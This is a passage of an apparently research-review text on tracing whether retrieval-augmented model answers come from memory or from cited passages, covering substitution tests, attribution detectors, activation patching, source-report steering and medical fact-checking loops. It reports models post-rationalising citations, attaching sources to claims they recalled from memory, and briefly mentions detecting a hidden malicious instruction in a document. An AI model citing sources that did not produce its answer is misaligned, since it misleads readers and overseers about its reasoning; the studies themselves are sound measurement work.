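| Change to the year | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
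| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

The original answers were the same in all three conditions, so if each claim had one fixed origin, the size of the edit would not affect the rate. The test therefore partly measures how readily a model rejects an implausible date, which can be the right response. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the smallest change as the closest approximation to provenance, because a date that is off by three years gives the model little reason to reject it.

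The Seljuk example has the same problem. The program treated only numbers from 1600 to 2029 as years and scaled all others, so 1037 became 1866. A model that kept the old date may have relied on the passages the first time and stopped using them only after the edit made them implausible.

### Discarded answers and objections

The researchers discarded 19% to 24% of the cases because the new answer gave neither the old number nor the new one. If the discarded claims came from memory more or less often than the rest, the rates are biased, and the direction of the bias cannot be determined from this test.

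In 140 cases, about a quarter of its total, the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, reported the altered number, stated the one it remembered and objected to the source. Llama did this five times, Qwen2.5-7B once and the smaller models never. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, Qwen2.5-14B gave the altered year, 2029, and added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error. About four-fifths of the objections concerned ordinary years, so impossible future dates were not the main cause.

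Abbas and colleagues counted these answers as contextual because they contained the altered number. Leaving them out would raise the 14B model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%, above Llama's. The ranking of the two models therefore depends on how the researchers classify answers that draw on both sources.

Three graduate students also judged 120 of this model's answers without seeing the automatic labels. When at least two of them agreed, their verdict matched the automatic label 82.8% of the time. In 18 of the 20 mismatches, the students chose memory and the automatic label was context. In 15 of those 18 answers, the model had followed the passage while objecting to it.

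### The error in the passage titles

Earlier human checks had found a more serious problem in the first version of the program, which edited the text of each passage but not its title. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could therefore give the year as 2029 in its text. A model that answered 2016 might have read it in the title, but the program counted the answer as coming from memory.

Depending on the condition, 31% to 95% of the cases attributed to the model's memory still had the original number in a title or in the question. The researchers corrected the program and repeated the test.

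| Model and question set | Rate before the correction | Rate after it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, main questions | 12.4% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, main questions | 18.7% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, main questions | 22.3% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, questions needing long explanations | 14.7% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, questions with many answers | 16.2% | 2.4% |

The error had roughly doubled the rates on the main questions and inflated the other two rates even more. It had also put all five original rates between 12% and 22%, which the team first took for a stable pattern across question sets. Other experiments that swap facts could have the same flaw if they leave the original answer in a heading, a link or a file name.

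### Citations on claims from memory

The four larger models attached citations about equally often to claims from memory and claims from retrieved sources, so a missing citation from these models is not a useful warning that a claim came from memory.

| Model | Parametric claims with a citation | Contextual claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 96% |
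| Qwen2.5-14B | 89% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 98% |

The two smallest models often left out citations for both kinds. When one of the larger models took a number from the passages, it cited a passage containing that number in 85.7% to 99.5% of cases.

Abbas and colleagues then tried to detect the parametric claims with entailment models. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Four entailment models, each applied to the answers of all six language models, averaged 0.532.

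The researchers explain this as post-rationalisation, in which the model picks a citation that agrees with its answer, so checking whether the citation supports the answer finds nothing wrong. This explanation is convincing for ordinary RAG answers, where the retrieved passage usually agrees with what the model memorised.

It does not fully explain the measured result, because the entailment models were given the altered passages. None of Qwen2.5-7B's 35 parametric claims cited a passage that contained its number, whereas 96.5% of the cited contextual claims did, so comparing the numbers could have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The main entailment model scored only 0.532 on the cited passages and gave the parametric claims a higher average score for support, 0.329 against 0.214. It evidently failed to detect the mismatched years. A stronger judge would probably detect them, but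 unaltered documents contain no such mismatch.

### Removing passages

Substitution needs a second answer for every claim, so the team looked for a signal that requires less computation, using the probabilities that a model assigns to its own words. They compared ten methods on the same claims, using the substitution labels as the correct answers.

*Leave-one-out* removes one passage at a time and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes. For passage i, the score is:

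score(i) = log p(answer | question, all passages) − log p(answer | question, all passages except i)

A high score means the answer depended on that passage. The method needs one run of the model for each passage, plus one with all of them. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) made it more than 300 times faster by reusing earlier computations, testing whole paragraphs before single sentences, and using a smaller model in place of the large one. The last shortcut is risky for tracing where an answer came from, because a smaller model has usually memorised less.

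*ContextCite* removes random combinations of sentences instead. It records the probability of the original answer after each removal, then fits a linear formula that gives every sentence a weight. The fit sets most weights to zero, since an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 random combinations were enough to score 98 sentences.

Removing passages should barely change the probability of a claim from memory, so these methods should give it a low score. They also give a low score when several passages contain the same fact, because the model can still read it in the others. Leave-one-out reached an average AUROC of about 0.61 across the six models. The team ran *ContextCite* only on Qwen2.5-7B, where it scored 0.507, which is no better than guessing.

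Trinh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different design. They trained three open models further on cybersecurity texts, then mixed passages from those texts with passages they had held back. They tested whether four methods, including *ContextCite* and a version of leave-one-out, could tell which passages the model had trained on. The best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. Three of the methods also gave lower scores after the extra training, even though the passages had not changed.

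Removal works much better when the model could not have known the content already. When a malicious instruction was hidden in a document, *ContextCite* ranked it as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. A model cannot have memorised an instruction that an attacker has just invented, so removing the instruction also removes its effect.

### Comparing predictions with and without the passages

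A different approach removes all the passages at once, which avoids the problem of repeated facts. Vankov, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *ConSens*, compare how surprising an answer is with and without its context. The surprise of a word is 1 divided by the probability the model gave it, and P is the average over the answer's main words, leaving out those already in the question. Their formula simplifies to:

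score = (P without context − P with context) / (P without context + P with context)

In their example, the question is "What is David Baker known for?" and the answer is that he is a biochemist and computational biologist. The answer's average surprise is about 3,978 without context and 186 with a sentence about his work on proteins, which gives a score of 0.91. A sentence about an English footballer of the same name makes the answer more surprising, and the score drops below −0.9.

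*ConSens* reached AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93 in its own tests but averaged only 0.70 on the substitution labels. Its own tests were easier. In one of them, ChatGPT wrote half of the answers with the passage and half without it, so the two kinds of answer could differ in content. In the substitution test, every model was given the passages, and *ConSens* had to detect whether the model had relied on them.

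Averaging also dilutes the signal, because a sentence of a dozen tokens may contain only one that matters. Abbas and colleagues therefore measured the difference at the disputed value:

contrast = log p(value | question, passages) − log p(value | question)

Both terms also depend on the part of the answer before the value. With made-up probabilities and natural logarithms, the calculation looks like this:

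| | Probability without passages | Probability with passages | Contrast | Average over 12 tokens if the others do not change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year the model has memorised | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Year the model has not memorised | 0.02 | 0.95 | 3.86 | 0.32 |

A small contrast suggests memory, because the model already gave the year a high probability. In a real sentence, the probabilities of the other eleven tokens also change a little, which can easily hide a difference as small as the one in the last column.

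This contrast had an average AUROC of 0.77. Two variants did slightly better, at 0.79. One measures the change in entropy (how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens), and the other compares the two full sets of probabilities.

For comparison, the team also tested *TrustMargin*, which Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built to choose the answer more likely to be right, rather than to find where an answer came from. A model answers once without passages and once with them, and the method uses the model's probabilities to choose between the two answers. It improved accuracy on Xu, Liu and colleagues' questions.

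| What the method measures | Average AUROC for provenance |
|---|---|
| Whether a passage supports the claim (main entailment model) | 0.51 |
| Which of two answers to trust (*TrustMargin*) | 0.46 |
| Effect of removing single passages (leave-one-out) | 0.61–0.62 |
| Effect of removing or keeping only the cited passages (the two halves of the *SelfCite* reward) | 0.59 and 0.67 |
| Change over the sentence with and without passages | 0.67–0.70 |
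| Change at the disputed value with and without passages | 0.77–0.79 |

The researchers ran the original software only for *ContextCite*. For the other methods, they rebuilt the quantity that each one computes. They also specified which number the last group of methods should examine, information a real system would not have. When Qwen2.5-7B's detector scanned every number in the answer instead, its AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.668. The detector ranked the right number first in 51.3% of answers, compared with 26.3% for a random choice.

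### What the model knew and what it used

The best signal comes almost entirely from the model's prediction before it sees the passages. On the five larger models, the probability of the value without passages was nearly as good a detector as the full contrast. The probability with passages was no better than guessing, because a supporting passage makes the model confident in the value whether or not the model had memorised it.

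The signal therefore shows whether the model knew the value. Knowing a value makes it possible to answer from memory, but the model can still take the value from the passage. Abbas and colleagues separated the two by asking Qwen2.5-7B each question without passages:

| Could the model give the value without passages? | Claims | Kept the old value after the edit | Followed the edited passages |
|---|---|---|---|
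| Yes | 220 | 29 (13.2%) | 191 |
| No | 205 | 6 (2.9%) | 199 |

Most parametric claims were in the first group, which is why the model's prior knowledge is a useful clue. But the model followed the passages for 191 of the 220 values it knew, so a detector that flagged every known value would be wrong 87% of the time. The AUROC within this group was 0.651, compared with 0.776 for all claims. The six cases in the second row may be facts that the model had stored but could not recall until related text prompted it.

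The substitution labels show which source the model follows when its sources conflict, but do not strictly prove which one it relied on when they agreed.

Abbas and colleagues did not test detectors that read a model's internal activity, such as the one in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026). In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) caution that their own internal signal shows earlier exposure to a document but does not prove which source an answer used.

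### When a warning is worth showing

A system could use a detector to flag claims that probably came from memory. Some flags would be wrong and would make the reader doubt a sound citation. Let the harm from one false flag be 1, and let c be the harm from missing a claim that came from memory. If c is 5, a miss is as bad as five false flags.

Precision, P, is the share of flags that are right. A correct flag avoids a miss and saves c, while a wrong flag costs 1. The average gain per flag is therefore:

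gain = P × c − (1 − P) = P(1 + c) − 1

The gain is positive only if P is greater than 1/(1 + c), which is 50% when c is 1, 25% when c is 3 and about 17% when c is 5.

Suppose a detector raises 100 flags at 20% precision, so that 20 are right and 80 are wrong. If c is 1, the right flags add 20 and the wrong ones subtract 80, for a net of −60. If c is 5, the right flags add 100, and the net is +20. The net is zero when c is 4.

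None of the six models passed the threshold for equal costs. The highest precision was 45%, for Qwen2.5-14B. A detector with an AUROC near 0.8 can still have low precision when few claims come from memory. For example, if 80 of 1,000 claims come from memory, a detector that catches half of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest raises 40 correct flags and 92 false ones, so its precision is only 30%.

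Flagging became worthwhile for some models when misses carried a higher penalty. With c at 3, it cut the total penalty by 32.1% for Qwen2.5-14B, 7.4% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 2.9% for Llama, but did not help the other three. The largest reduction was 46%, for Qwen2.5-14B with c at 5 and 35% of claims flagged. In that calculation about one in five of the model's claims was parametric, so even flagging every claim would have reduced the total penalty, and the detector's ranking of the claims reduced it further.

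The paper does not estimate c for any profession. Missing a claim could do serious harm if it gave an outdated drug dose, but much less if it gave a film's release year. The rule also assumes that the reader can act on a flag, which may mean checking a newer or independent source as well as the cited passage.

### Other models, facts and fields

The substitution results come from open models with at most 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. The trend within the Qwen family suggests that larger models might have higher rates, but the researchers did not test this. Larger models may also flag altered sources as wrong more often, which would leave fewer answers that fit the two labels.

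Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, tested 15 systems, including commercial ones, with similar edits. They used medical exam questions in English and Chinese as well as general questions. They changed one statement to support a particular wrong answer, then counted how often a model gave that answer to questions it had answered correctly closed-book. The table gives the results for the English medical questions.

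| System | Told to trust the documents even if they seem mistaken | Allowed to overrule the documents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 21.4% | 9.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.7% | 8.2% |
| Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on average | 40.3% | 23.4% |

The commercial models adopted the false answer less often, which fits the idea that stronger models rely more on memory when it conflicts with the sources. Models that did not adopt the false answer may have hedged or given another answer, so the remaining cases cannot all be counted as answers from memory. The instruction mattered, as in the earlier conflict experiments, here by a factor of about two. The team studied answers, not citations, and does not report how often these models cite a passage for a claim they remembered.

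Abbas and colleagues edited only numbers, and other kinds of fact may behave differently. When Longpre and colleagues replaced an answer with one of the wrong type, such as a date with an organisation, models kept the original more often if it was a number or date than if it was a name. Also, only 132 of 800 long explanations and 174 of 800 answers to list questions contained a suitable number, and these yielded four and three parametric claims respectively, too few to test a detector. The program's simple text matching caused further errors, such as finding "1982" inside "1982–83", but removing the affected claims changed Qwen2.5-7B's rate only from 8.2% to 8.0%.

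None of the substitution questions came from medicine or law. Doses, thresholds and filing deadlines are numbers too, so a hospital or law firm could run the test on its own documents. It would have to replace the number in every passage, heading and table, and keep the change small enough to be plausible. Substitution also works on commercial models whose token probabilities are unavailable, because it needs only control of the passages and a second answer. The detectors need those probabilities both with and without the passages.

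## What happens inside the model when it cites a source

Researchers can test a model from the outside by planting words or changing facts in its input and comparing the answers. With access to the model's weights, they can also read and alter the numbers it computes between input and answer. This might help with the hardest case, in which memory and the document would give the same answer.

### Attention heads, feed-forward layers and the cache

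Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3.1 8B). The model keeps a list of numbers for each token, called its hidden state, and each layer adds two updates to it:

new state = old state + attention update + feed-forward update

*Attention heads* carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For example, after "The capital of Uganda is", a head can bring over information from the word "Kampala" in a document earlier in the input. *Feed-forward layers* work on one token at a time and hold many of the facts the model learned in training. The division between attention as reading and feed-forward layers as memory is only approximate, because feed-forward layers also process what attention brings in, and attention can move facts recalled from training as well as facts copied from the input.

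For each token, every layer of the model stores a *key*, which affects how strongly later tokens attend to it, and a *value*, which holds the information they receive. This key-value cache lets the model produce each new word without reprocessing the whole text. A token's entries depend on everything before it, so the question "What is the capital of France?" leaves different entries after a document about France than after a sentence about snow.

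*Activation patching* tests what an internal state contributes. Researchers run the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, copy a state from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes.

### What triggers a citation in Llama 3.1 8B

Van Dort and Heuss used activation patching to find the components of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that affect whether it adds a citation. They asked the model each simple factual question twice, once with a short document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant document of the same form. They instructed the model to cite the document if it was relevant, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation.

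Suppose the relevant document states that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. Once the model has written "The capital of Uganda is Kampala", it can open a bracket for a citation or end the sentence with a full stop. The researchers used the difference between the logits of these two tokens, D, to measure how strongly the model leaned towards citing. They then copied a state from the relevant run into the irrelevant one and calculated:

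score = (D after patching − D irrelevant) / (D relevant − D irrelevant)

In a hypothetical example, if D is 4 in the relevant run, −2 in the irrelevant run and 1 after patching, the score is 3/6, or 0.5, which means the copied state has restored half of the tendency to cite. The researchers also patched in the opposite direction to find the states that are necessary for a citation.

Van Dort and Heuss conclude that many components throughout the model's layers must all contribute before it cites a source, which makes citation easier to prevent than to cause. Copying one helpful attention head from the relevant run typically restored 10–30% of the tendency to cite, but corrupting one particular head in the middle layers removed more than 60% of it.

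Much of the effect came from matching names. "Uganda" appears in both the relevant document and the question. The question has the same words in both runs, but replacing the model's internal state at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation. That state evidently carried information about whether the name had appeared in the document.

A matching name is a sensible first sign of relevance, but a document can mention Uganda without naming its capital. The experiment included no such documents, because the relevant document always contained both the name and the answer, so it does not show how often the model would cite one that matched only the name. The finding does fit the planting test, in which a few matching words led the model to cite a document.

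Van Dort and Heuss report that the state at the answer token, "Kampala", was not among the most important for the citation, as it should have been if the citation depended on the model having taken its answer from the document. They suggest that the citation can come from a separate process that runs alongside the one producing the answer.

The researchers' evidence for this separation is limited. They did not trace how the model produces the answer, and the two processes may share components. The later layers also combine the earlier signals at the answer token, so that token's state has some role.

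### Turning citations up and down

Van Dort and Heuss then multiplied the outputs of the components they had found by a fixed number to see whether this would correct mistakes.

| Test | Multiplier | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing citations, one document | 1.2 | More than 90% restored |
| Citations to an irrelevant document | 0.6 | 9 of 13 removed |
| Citing exactly the documents needed, on 6,808 questions with several documents | 1.2 | Rose from 0.1% to 2.4% |
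| Correct answer and exactly the documents needed, on the same questions | 1.3 | Rose from 4 questions to 124 |

These results confirm that the components affect citations. On the full set of single-document questions, a higher multiplier increased correct citations and, slightly, spurious ones, while a lower multiplier reduced both. The components seem to control how readily the model cites rather than whether a citation is faithful.

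The gain on questions with several documents is 31-fold, but 124 questions are still only 1.8% of the total. The strict count misses some citations in other formats, such as "from Document 1". The share of correct answers on these questions also rose, from 55% to 64%. Strengthening the citation components therefore seems to have helped the model use the documents, which is some evidence that citing and answering are not completely separate.

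### Asking the model where its answer came from

A user could also ask the model directly whether an answer came from the document or from its own knowledge. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, studied how models produce their replies to this question, which they call source reports. They compared three explanations:

- the model looks at the document again;
- the model checks whether the answer fits what it knows;
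- the model uses a trace that it left in the cache while answering.

The researchers tested four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on a pool of 155 facts, such as capitals, chemical symbols and book authors. Each question came with a one-sentence document. For the capital of France, the document could be correct (Paris), false (Tokyo), about another country, or a neutral sentence about snow. The researchers prompted the models to follow a relevant document even if it conflicted with what the models knew. All the documents for one fact had the same number of tokens, so the later parts of the cache lined up and the researchers could swap them between runs.

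The researchers edited the cache after the model had answered but before they asked about the source. In one test, the model had read that the capital was Tokyo and answered "Tokyo". The researchers then deleted the document from the cache or replaced it with an irrelevant one. None of the four models changed its source report, although they could quote the replacement document. The reports also stayed the same when a model had answered "Paris" from memory and the researchers then inserted a document that gave Paris as the capital. The models were therefore not rereading the document to report their source.

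The next test used pairs of runs with the same question and the same answer. In one run, the model answered "Paris" after reading the correct document and reported the document as its source. In the other, it answered "Paris" after reading the sentence about snow and reported its own knowledge as the source. Afendulev and colleagues copied the cache entries for the question and answer, but not the document, from one run into the other. Every eligible report, in all four models and in both directions, changed to match the run that supplied the entries. Because the answer was "Paris" in both runs, the model checking its answer against memory could not explain the change.

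In three of the four models, copying only the question's entries changed 75–100% of the reports, while copying only the answer's entries changed 0–3%. The larger OLMo model was less consistent, and its reports changed every time only when both parts were copied together.

### Steering the report and the answer

The researchers also changed source reports without copying a whole cache. For the question and for the answer, they averaged the cached values in each layer and calculated the typical difference between runs with a supporting document and runs with an irrelevant one:

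direction = average(values with supporting document − values with irrelevant document)

new value = old value ± α × direction

Adding the direction makes the cache more like that of a run with a supporting document, and subtracting it does the opposite. The number α sets the strength of the change. The researchers calculated the direction from some kinds of fact, such as capitals, and tested it on others, such as painters.

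With α at 3, this edit reversed 98.9–100% of the reports in the two smaller models, depending on the model and document. Random directions of the same size reversed at most 1.1%. In the conditions that Afendulev and colleagues checked, the models could still repeat their answer and quote the document after steering, so the edit had not simply damaged the cache.

Applying the same direction while the model was still answering also changed which source the answer came from, even though the instruction in the prompt always favoured the opposite source.

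| Direction of steering | OLMo-3-7B answers switched | Qwen3-8B answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| From document to memory | 71% | 51% |
| From memory to document | 85% | 73% |

Random directions switched at most 4.1% of answers, except when used to steer OLMo towards the document, where they switched 24%. The trace therefore has some connection to the choice of source, as well as to the model's later report.

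### What the source reports leave open

Before editing anything, Afendulev and colleagues discarded every run in which the answer or the source report differed from what they expected for that kind of document, so the figure of 100% is not an accuracy rate. They kept 92–100% of runs in most conditions and 81–82% in one, where the smaller OLMo model often refused to answer. The filter makes sense for an experiment on causes, because each edit starts from a known answer and report. But the results apply only to reports that already matched expectations, and the researchers state that they have not established how accurate source reports are in general.

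The expected report may also be wrong in the case that matters most for citations, where the document gives the correct answer. When the document gave Paris as the capital, the researchers expected the model to name the document as its source. But they had chosen facts the model could recall without help, so it may have answered from memory instead. A report of "context" would then be a post-rationalisation, and the experiment would have counted it as correct.

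Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that the trace may record that useful evidence was available, that the model used it, or both. They tried to separate these possibilities by keeping a false document in place and changing the instruction. A model should answer "Tokyo" and report the document as its source when told to follow the document, but answer "Paris" and report its own knowledge when told to prefer its memory. The smaller OLMo model met every requirement on 48.4% of items, and the smaller Qwen model did so on 77.9%.

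In those items, the report changed even though the same relevant document was present both times, so the report did not depend only on whether relevant evidence was available. But the answer and the instruction had also changed, and either could have influenced the report.

The main results also held on longer text. With Wikipedia paragraphs, 97.2–100% of reports followed the copied question and answer. The researchers did not repeat the steering on these paragraphs, and they used only one wording of the question about the source.

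### Detectors that separate reading from remembering

A detector based on internal states would be more practical than patching if it could flag suspect claims as the model writes. An early attempt, by Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, gave each token two kinds of score:

- The *external context score* takes the context tokens that an attention head attends to most and measures how similar their hidden states are to that of the new token.
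- The *parametric knowledge score* measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the model's predictions for the next word.

The detector selects the heads and layers whose scores are most closely linked to errors and combines them:

risk = α × (sum of parametric scores) − β × (sum of context scores)

The weights α and β are positive and come from labelled examples. The risk is high when feed-forward layers changed the prediction a lot and the new text had little in common with the passages the model attended to. On three Llama models and two sets of answers, the method reached AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.84. Its advantage over simpler methods was sometimes small. With Llama 2 13B on RAGTruth, for example, it scored 0.824, against 0.809 for a classifier trained on hidden states without this division.

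*ReDeEP* predicts whether an answer contradicts its documents or lacks support in them, but does not test whether the model took the answer from them. If the model recalls a fact from memory and then cites a document that also contains it, the citation is post-rationalised, but the detector should still report no error.

Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, question the idea that errors come from too much memory. They examined the models' internal state at the citation number in long reports written by 3- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models from up to 15 documents. Feed-forward updates were larger for correct citations than for wrong ones. They also criticise *ReDeEP*'s context score for mixing attention to the documents with attention to the instructions and the first token, which serves other purposes. Their own detector improved on earlier methods by up to 37.5% in AUROC,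 though the data included only 200 wrong citations from the two models combined.

*FACTUM* suggests that strong feed-forward activity may reflect the model confirming the document against its memory. The activity could also be a sign of post-rationalisation. The paper can't distinguish these explanations because it counts a citation as correct if the document supports the claim.

### A signal that disappeared under a stricter test

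In May 2026, Yu and colleagues compared models' hidden states with and without a document. They expected a document from the training data to change these states differently from an unfamiliar one. They used Wikipedia passages from before March 2017, which the models had probably trained on, and passages from after February 2018 as the unfamiliar group.

The change in hidden states separated the two groups with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.95 across nine open models. Methods based on the probability the model assigned to the text reached only 0.55 to 0.60. The hidden-state signal remained when the passages were matched by topic, but its AUROCs fell to between 0.48 and 0.55 on another set of documents. Even the strongest signal could show only that the model had been exposed to a document before.

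In October, a second paper by Yu and colleagues, *The Attribution Blind Spot*, largely undermined the earlier result. A simple classifier that used only the words in the passages, and no language model, reached 0.965 on the same examples. Old and new Wikipedia articles evidently differ in wording, so the hidden states may have reflected those differences rather than the model's earlier exposure to the text.

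The team then used five Pythia models, for which the exact order of the training data is known, to compare text a model had already trained on with text that came later in the same shuffled collection. The AUROCs were 0.505 to 0.510, no better than guessing. The largest of these models has only 2.8 billion parameters, so the test does not rule out a signal in bigger ones. A test on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model gave an AUROC of 0.508, but it had too few independent groups of examples to detect a weak signal reliably.

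The second paper had more success with knowledge conflicts. For each question, the researchers compared the model's hidden states after a passage that agreed with its memory and after one that contradicted it. On 112 answers from Llama 3.1 8B, the size of the difference predicted with an AUROC of 0.960 whether the model would follow the document or its memory. Movement along one fitted direction was a much weaker predictor, with an AUROC of 0.593.

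The ranking reversed when the signals were used to steer the models. Pushing the hidden states along the fitted direction switched 24 of 110 answers from memory to the document, while a change of the same size that ignored direction switched none. The steered models still answered correctly 97.8% of the time when document and memory agreed. A signal that predicts which source a model will use is therefore not necessarily the best one for controlling that choice.

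None of this identifies the source when document and memory agree. Hidden states contain information that the answer lacks, but training a detector requires examples with known sources, which are easiest to find where document and memory conflict. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* also favours constructing such contrasts. A detector trained on conflicts may not work on ordinary answers, where the two sources rarely disagree.

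### How a trace can exist without guiding the citation

Afendulev and colleagues found that a model's cache holds information related to the source of an answer, while van Dort and Heuss found that citations depend heavily on matching names. Both can be true, because a model may hold information about the source that it can use when asked directly, yet still produce its citations by a simpler rule. Training usually rewards citations that look right to a reader, and a matching name is often enough for that.

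The two findings may also be closer than they seem. In both experiments, much of the information was in the model's internal state at the question, before it had written any answer. At that point the model could have detected that the document is relevant, but it had not yet produced the fact. If the source report and the citation both rely mainly on that sign of relevance, the report would be little more faithful than the citation. The steering of answers and the test with the same false document suggest that the trace contains more than a sign of relevance, but neither result is conclusive.

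The experiments used different models, so they do not show that the trace and the citation ever disagree within one model. A direct test would slightly change the fact in the document to find out which source a model follows, then ask that model to cite a source and report where its answer came from. If the report was right more often than the citation, developers could train the model to use the trace when it cites.

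### Who can use these methods

Patching, steering and detectors based on hidden states all require access to the model's internal states, which in practice means having the weights. A hospital or law firm could use these methods on an open model it runs itself. A customer who reaches a commercial model over the internet can ask where an answer came from, but usually cannot use these methods to check what the answer depends on. For those models, the developer or auditors with special access have to do the checking.

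No detector described here has been shown to identify the source of an ordinary, correct answer, and this may be a bigger obstacle than speed. The monitoring server that Yu and colleagues built for their first paper took 238 milliseconds on average, although they did not test it in real use. The citation experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and none of the work tested medical or legal questions specifically.

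## Systems that trace each claim to a passage

No detector can yet identify the source of an ordinary, correct answer, so some developers instead build systems that check each claim in a finished answer against a trusted document and show the reader the matching passage. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system for cancer questions. The system splits an answer into atomic facts, the smallest statements a reader could check one at a time, such as "Trastuzumab is indicated for HER2-positive breast cancer".

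### The checking loop

Vladika and colleagues cut guidelines on prostate and breast cancer into overlapping passages of 512 tokens. In the main experiments, GPT-4o carried out every step:

1. **Answer.** It writes a first answer from the seven passages closest to the question.
2. **Split.** It divides the answer into atomic facts, typically about seven.
3. **Judge.** The system retrieves seven new passages for each fact, and GPT-4o labels the fact true or false.
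4. **Correct.** GPT-4o rewrites the false facts, and the system checks them again, for up to three rounds.
5. **Rewrite.** GPT-4o works the corrected facts back into the full answer.

The language model is then prompted to pick the guideline passage that best matches each fact, so the reader can open it. The system also accepts the user's question as evidence, because no guideline can confirm a patient's age or test results.

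The split resembles the one in SourceCheckup. Each claim should also make sense on its own, as the instructions for a similar medical checker in *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) require.

### One answer through the loop

This example is made up, but the error in it is real. A doctor asks whether a pacemaker recording of 172 beats per minute is fast enough to count as an atrial high-rate episode, a burst of rapid beating in the heart's upper chambers. The model's answer makes three claims: that these episodes start at 175 beats per minute, that the patient's recording was 172, and that the recording is therefore too slow.

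| Claim | Evidence | Verdict | Corrected claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes start at 175 beats per minute | Guideline passage giving 170 | False | They start at 170 |
| The device recorded 172 | The doctor's question | True | No change |
| A rate of 172 is too slow | Guideline passage giving 170 | False | It is fast enough |

The final answer corrects the threshold, reverses the conclusion and links to the guideline passage. If the system had corrected only the threshold, the conclusion would no longer have followed from it.

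The wrong threshold comes from *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026), which tested a similar loop on heart guidelines. Its checker accepted the number 175 in two different answers.

### Gains and remaining errors

Vladika and colleagues tested their system on 215 questions, whose answers contained 1,825 atomic facts. Medically trained raters judged the verdicts and compared each final answer with the first one.

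| Questions | Number | False facts caught | Flags that were right | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, used to tune the system | 50 | 78% | 66% | 20% | 8% |
| Prostate and breast cancer | 60 | 47% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Real cases from a hospital tumour board | 40 | 46% | 85% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Neurology | 65 | 52% | 86% | 7.7% | 3% |

Outside the tuning questions, the checker missed about half of the false facts. It flagged nothing in most answers to the guideline questions, which left little room for improvement. The tumour board cases were harder because no guideline passage answered them directly, and half of those answers improved. This is one of the less secure results, because a single supervised rater judged those cases, whereas four blinded physicians rated the 60 test questions. The checker also caught only about a quarter of the hallucinations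 in the tumour board cases. The 80% detection rate in the paper's abstract is for another model, MedGemma 27B, on the tuning questions.

The fact-checking loop also raised the scores of all 16 models on a separate test of guideline knowledge, graded by GPT-4o. Small models gained most. GPT-4o itself improved more when asked to criticise and rewrite its own answer, which added 2.9 points, compared with 1.1 for fact-checking. This simpler method improved answers without giving the reader links to trace their claims. Fact-checking used about ten times as many tokens as writing the first answer.

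GPT-4o sometimes linked a fact to the wrong passage. Its first choice was correct for 75% of the facts, and its top three choices included the correct passage for 91.9%. Like other citations added afterwards, even a correct link shows only that the passage supports the fact, not that the model got the fact from it. A corrected fact is more likely to have come from the guideline, because the model was given the evidence when it rewrote the fact.

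Masimov and colleagues examined the checker's mistakes in more detail. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions without documents, and a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, checked each claim against five guideline passages. People then audited all 606 flags from the first round of checking. They found that 284 flags marked real hallucinations and 235 were the checker's mistakes. The rest concerned claims that another source supported or that matched a different version of the guideline. Wrong flags matter because the system corrects answers based on them. The correction step introduced 17 of the 49 real errors still flagged in the final answers.

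The paper reports that only 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error, but this figure leaves out errors the checker had accepted. A doctor's blind review of 100 accepted claims led to an estimate that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong, or about 452 across 1,920 answers. That is nearly one for every four answers, though the total could be anywhere from 95 to 963. The five errors the doctor found were small changes to a threshold, a patient group or the strength of a recommendation, and none was a made-up claim.

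### Designs that leave less room for memory

Checking afterwards lets the model write whatever it likes first. Other designs restrict what it can write or cite.

In a method that Slobodkin and colleagues called "attribute first, then generate", the model selects passages from the source and then writes from them, so the evidence is always chosen before the sentence is written. The model can still add details it remembers from training as it writes. The answer also leaves out any relevant passages the model failed to select.

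When Zhang and colleagues tested models that attached quotations as they wrote, the models sometimes added details that the quotations did not contain. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be told about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy to prevent pre-eclampsia. Its quotation covered the aspirin, the dose and the purpose, but not the 12 weeks. For every model, added details like this accounted for most of the claims that the quotations did not fully support. A smaller number of claims strengthened a recommendation or widened the group of patients it applied to. Telling the models that the quotation must cover every point reduced the problem for most of them but did not eliminate it.

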